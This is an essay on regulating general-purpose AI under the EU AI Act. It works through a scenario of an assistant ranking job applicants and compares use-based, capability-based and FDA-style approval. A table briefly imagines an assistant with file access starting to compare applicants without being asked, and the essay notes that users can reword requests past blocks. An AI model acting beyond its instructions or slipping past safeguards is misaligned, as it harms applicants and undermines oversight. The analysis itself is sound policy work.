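A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a surgical robot, or because its purpose appears on a list in the Act. The list covers only certain uses within eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example.

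The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data behind it, document how it works, make human oversight possible, and test its accuracy. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. For most listed uses, including hiring, the provider does this itself. So a company can usually start selling even a high-risk system without any authority examining its evidence, which the FDA would not allow for a new drug.

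According to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, intended purpose is a concept from product safety law that fits systems such as ChatGPT poorly because they have no specific purpose.

### Why general-purpose models have their own rules

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. The model behind it could write a poem or compare job applicants, so it had no single purpose to classify. Companies that built products on such models also needed information that only the model's developer had. The Council and the European Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) summarizes the law as now regulating systems by their risks and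 general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that a model becomes part of a system when someone adds what people need to use it, such as a user interface. One company often provides both the model and the system. As the model's provider, it must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

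The Act places further duties on developers of the most capable models, which it classes as carrying systemic risk. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any large-scale risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A computing cluster performing 10¹⁹ calculations a second would reach that total in about twelve days.

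A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one of the Code's commitments, which requires a developer to decide who in the company oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The commitment applies regardless of what customers use the model for.

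In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
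| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines, and most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. The Code of Practice doesn't give model developers that assurance, and the Commission had not yet requested standards for them.

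### An assistant that ranks job applicants

Suppose a developer trains a model and sells a general assistant built on it. The terms of service forbid customers from using the assistant for hiring decisions. An employer buys it for all its staff, and a recruiter pastes in 200 CVs and asks for the ten best applicants. Suppose also that this happens after the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

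The developer is responsible for the model under the general-purpose chapter, whatever uses its terms of service forbid. The assistant may also be high-risk, depending on how the developer presents it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does "not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses". Banning a use in the terms of service doesn't exclude it if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. If the developer's website shows a recruiter comparing candidates, the developer is the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is only a deployer.

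DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed assistants are high-risk, and notes that many companies advertise theirs for human resources work. Under the European draft, a developer that advertises a general assistant without mentioning hiring has probably still made hiring an intended use. American drug law has the opposite default, so a drug company that doesn't mention enhancement has generally not made it an intended use.

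Now suppose the developer excludes hiring in all its material, so that the assistant isn't high-risk when the employer buys it. Ranking applicants is a listed use. In its draft chapter on the list, the European Commission treats a tool that scores or ranks candidates as high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. A provider can claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as scheduling interviews or organising CVs in a searchable database, but not for ranking. A tool that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy is outside the listed use, because the applicant controls it.

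Under *Article 25* of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the Brussels think tank CERRE in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gives an example. A company connects its own software to a general assistant, writes a prompt template and sells or uses the result as a tool that ranks CVs. The company becomes the provider because it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose, even though it hasn't changed the underlying technology.

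The recruiter in the example has not built anything. CERRE considers it unclear whether an employer becomes a provider when its staff use a company-wide assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates but still rank them by hand. Asking the assistant for a ranking is closer to the listed use, but intended purpose is defined by what the provider has written and said, so the recruiter does not change it by pasting in 200 CVs.

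The text therefore allows two readings. The employer may have given the assistant a new purpose and become its provider, which is close to DLA Piper's view that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its purpose. Or the recruiter may have misused the assistant. Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, so the assistant would stay out of the high-risk category and nobody would have a provider's duties. The Commission's draft gives the second reading some support by equating "intended to be used" with the purpose "as defined by the provider".

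The first reading fits the aim of Article 25 better, since otherwise applicants would lose protection whenever a developer banned the use of its system for hiring and an employer ignored the ban. But it would be harsh if one recruiter, acting against company policy, could turn an employer into the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. A sensible test would be whether the employer organised the practice or knowingly tolerated it.

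If the employer does become the provider, it needs information about a model it didn't build. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 25 has listed what the original provider must supply, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to supply any of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The developer banned such use, so it doesn't have to help, and the employer probably couldn't complete the assessment alone. To comply, the employer would have to stop ranking applicants this way or buy a product made for hiring.

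| What happens | Who is the provider of a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| The developer bans hiring in its terms but promotes it in its advertising | The developer |
| The developer excludes hiring consistently, and another company builds a CV-ranking tool on the assistant | The company that built the tool |
| The developer excludes hiring consistently, and a recruiter pastes CVs into the assistant | The employer or nobody |
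| The assistant has access to the employer's files and starts comparing applicants without being asked | Unclear |

CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to the last case because nobody chose the new purpose. The Commission's draft covers groups of AI agents only if their linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose.

The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of these questions. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for the final classification guidelines, but they do not appear to have been published by early December. Neither set of guidelines will bind the courts. European laws on discrimination and data protection already apply to the employer in every row of the table, so an applicant whom the assistant ranked lower because of her sex has a claim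 whoever the provider is.

### Regulating each use

Some researchers think lawmakers should focus on what people do with AI, not on the models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that older AI systems were easier to regulate because each did a defined task, usually to support a decision about someone. Decisions about jobs, loans and flats raised similar worries about unfairness, secrecy and lack of accountability, so the same rules could cover all of them.

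A general-purpose model can also support such decisions, but it can write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code too. The main worry may be unsuitable content in a story, an invented legal citation in a contract, or a security flaw in code. Wang and colleagues argue that a rule for the model itself has to ignore these details. Regulators can then measure only technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. These are poor guides to harm, so the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

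They make a similar point about testing. A task-specific system has an obvious target to test against, a limited range of inputs, and results that other testers can reproduce. Tests of a general model measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and a good score may predict little about how well the model ranks applicants for a warehouse job. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and their effects, relying sparingly on technical measures, and considering everything that can cause or limit harm in a given use, not just the AI.

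In the hiring example, a regulator following this approach would examine how the employer selects people, because that is what affects applicants. But the approach depends on someone taking responsibility for each use. It works well for a company that sells a hiring tool, less well for thousands of employers whose staff have a general assistant open all day, and hardly at all for a criminal who uses a model to write malicious software.

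### Regulating what a model can do

That last case is the best argument for regulating models directly. If a model can help an amateur make a dangerous weapon, the danger exists before anyone names a purpose for the model, and listing its lawful uses won't contain it. The developer is also in the best position to deal with the danger, because it knows how it trained the model and can correct a fault once for everyone, while a company that builds on the model sees only its answers.

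Personal data in a model raises a similar issue. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the data used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures for users, which did not change anything the model might already have learned.

Other faults lie in the product built on the model. Sun and colleagues also discuss a Chinese criminal case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the app rather than the underlying model, because the app's own components had led the model to produce the material. Rules that assign different duties for models and systems need a clear boundary between the two. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than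 80 policy documents and standards, and found no consistent boundary. They propose that the model is the trained parameters and their architecture, and that everything added to it, including the interface, belongs to the system.

The computing threshold is a weakness of the European version. Calculations are easy to count, but a developer may find a way to train an equally capable model with fewer of them. Regulators can instead test for a particular dangerous ability, but if they don't find it, they may only have failed to prompt the model in the right way. Rules for models also do little for job applicants, because a model that passes every test for dangerous abilities can still rank applicants from expensive universities higher.

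### Requiring approval before sale

The third proposal is to require developers to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a drug. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew mainly on the FDA's treatment of software and high-risk medical devices. It recommended putting the burden of proof on developers, giving regulators wide access to information, and requiring approval at set points in a model's development and release. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, developed the comparison. It stressed that the FDA can make companies produce evidence because it can keep their products off the market, and that the agency requires them to show both that a product is safe and that it works.

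Allergan's frown-line trials partly support this argument, since the company ran them to win permission to advertise that use. AI companies are under commercial pressure to release quickly, and an authority that can refuse approval gives them a reason to finish testing first.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell replied that a simple copy of FDA-style approval would fit the most advanced models badly. The product a regulator would approve is hard to define, nobody knows enough about some of the possible harms to estimate their probability, and responsibility is spread over many companies. Carpenter and Ezell still thought that better tests and experience with other rules could make approval more practical. Wang and colleagues' later criticism of model testing adds to the difficulty, since approval based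 on unreliable tests could give the public false confidence.

The proposal also doesn't specify what the regulator would approve. The FDA approves a drug for a particular indication, but a general-purpose model has none. A regulator could approve each important use, such as ranking applicants, which would be a stricter form of use-based regulation. It could instead check a model for dangerous abilities before approving its release, which would be stricter capability regulation. Approval is therefore more a choice about when to require evidence and who must supply it than an alternative to the other two positions. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI takes the use-based approach.

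Approving a defined use seems more workable than approving a whole model, because the regulator would know what to test. But employers and developers would have to spend time and money on it, and the European Union does not require it for hiring. Reviewing a whole model before release is easier to justify when a failure could kill many people and testers can measure the relevant ability reasonably well.

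### Where the comparison with medicine holds

AI differs from drugs in ways that make some medical controls easier to use and others harder:

| Difference from drugs | Controls it strengthens | Controls it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| No prescriber or pharmacy between maker and user | – | Requiring a diagnosis, controlled distribution |
| The maker can often see how people use it | Measuring use after sale | – |
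| The maker can change it after sale | Restricting or withdrawing a use | – |
| Anyone can download some models | Review before release | Measuring, restricting and withdrawing |
| Updates can add abilities | Repeated review | One-off approval |
| Testing doesn't require patients | Trials of a stated use | – |

The lack of a prescriber to control access to general-purpose AI matters less than it seems, because the growth of stimulant prescribing shows how easily such control can weaken. The lack of a doctor's duty to the patient matters more, because that duty is a main reason the law trusts doctors to prescribe off-label. A recruiter who uses an assistant against its terms works for the employer and may harm an applicant who never chose the tool. The case for leaving unapproved uses to the user's judgement is therefore weaker in hiring than in medicine. An employer can restore some control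 by deciding which staff may use the assistant and for what.

Measurement should be much easier than it is for drugs. Researchers in Quebec had to get doctors to record a reason for every prescription, but a request to an AI assistant often includes the reason. A developer can also combine data from many customers. Suppose that the assistant shortlists 20 per cent of the men and 16 per cent of the equally qualified women:

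- one employer, with 100 men and 100 women: 20 men and 16 women shortlisted, a gap that chance could easily produce
- fifty such employers, with 5,000 men and 5,000 women: 1,000 men and 800 women shortlisted, a gap that chance would almost never produce

No single employer could detect this bias from its own figures. The developer could if it were allowed to examine the data, but contracts with business customers often limit what it may read or keep, and applicants may not want another company studying their CVs. The developer also has a reason not to check, because finding that many recruiters ignore its ban would show that the use was foreseeable. A regulator could require developers to publish counts of certain uses without identifying anyone.

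A developer that finds a harmful use can try to block it for every customer on the same day. Neither an FDA warning nor the criminal law on growth hormone works that quickly. But a block on ranking people may also stop a teacher from using the AI to choose a school football team, and users can reword a request until it gets through. A written rule alone may also fail, as in the experiment where two chatbots gave emergency medical advice despite their instructions.

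All these advantages disappear if the developer lets people download the model. The developer can't see what they do with their copies, and it can't change or recall them. Others can retrain the model for a new task without knowing how it was built, as Wang and colleagues note. Existing copies also keep working after the developer withdraws the model, whereas the lawful supply of fenfluramine stopped when its maker withdrew the drug.

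Review before release is therefore more valuable for downloadable models, because the developer loses control of them once they are released. It is also harder, since reviewers must consider how other people could modify the model as well as what it already does. Strict review would also limit the benefits of downloadable models, which let hospitals and employers keep sensitive data on their own computers and let independent researchers study how a model works. The AI Act excuses developers of free, openly licensed models from some documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

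Updates complicate approval even when the developer keeps control. A pill approved in 2002 has the same active ingredient today, but an AI assistant may change overnight, gaining the ability to analyse video or operate other software. Kellogg and colleagues point out that hospitals may not always know when a supplier has changed a model. An update can also affect other products. CERRE imagines a hospital in which one system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and others use that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it.

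The AI Act requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system, unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment. If a supplier replaces the model underlying a purpose-built hiring tool, the tool's provider can check whether it still meets the standard it met before. A general assistant that was never high-risk has no original assessment to compare an update with. CERRE also notes that providers can choose how broadly to write the first assessment. A very broad one would let them make large changes without a new review.

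AI's clearest advantage over drugs is in testing. A drug company has to recruit volunteers and wait for the drug to act. To test an assistant for hiring bias, a regulator could submit thousands of invented CVs in pairs that differ only in the applicant's name, and have the results the same afternoon. It could repeat the test after every update without putting any applicant at risk. This would give a regulator of uses much of the evidence that Wang and colleagues find lacking for general models, because ranking applicants for a particular job is a defined task. To learn how recruiters act on the rankings, the regulator would still need to study real hiring decisions.
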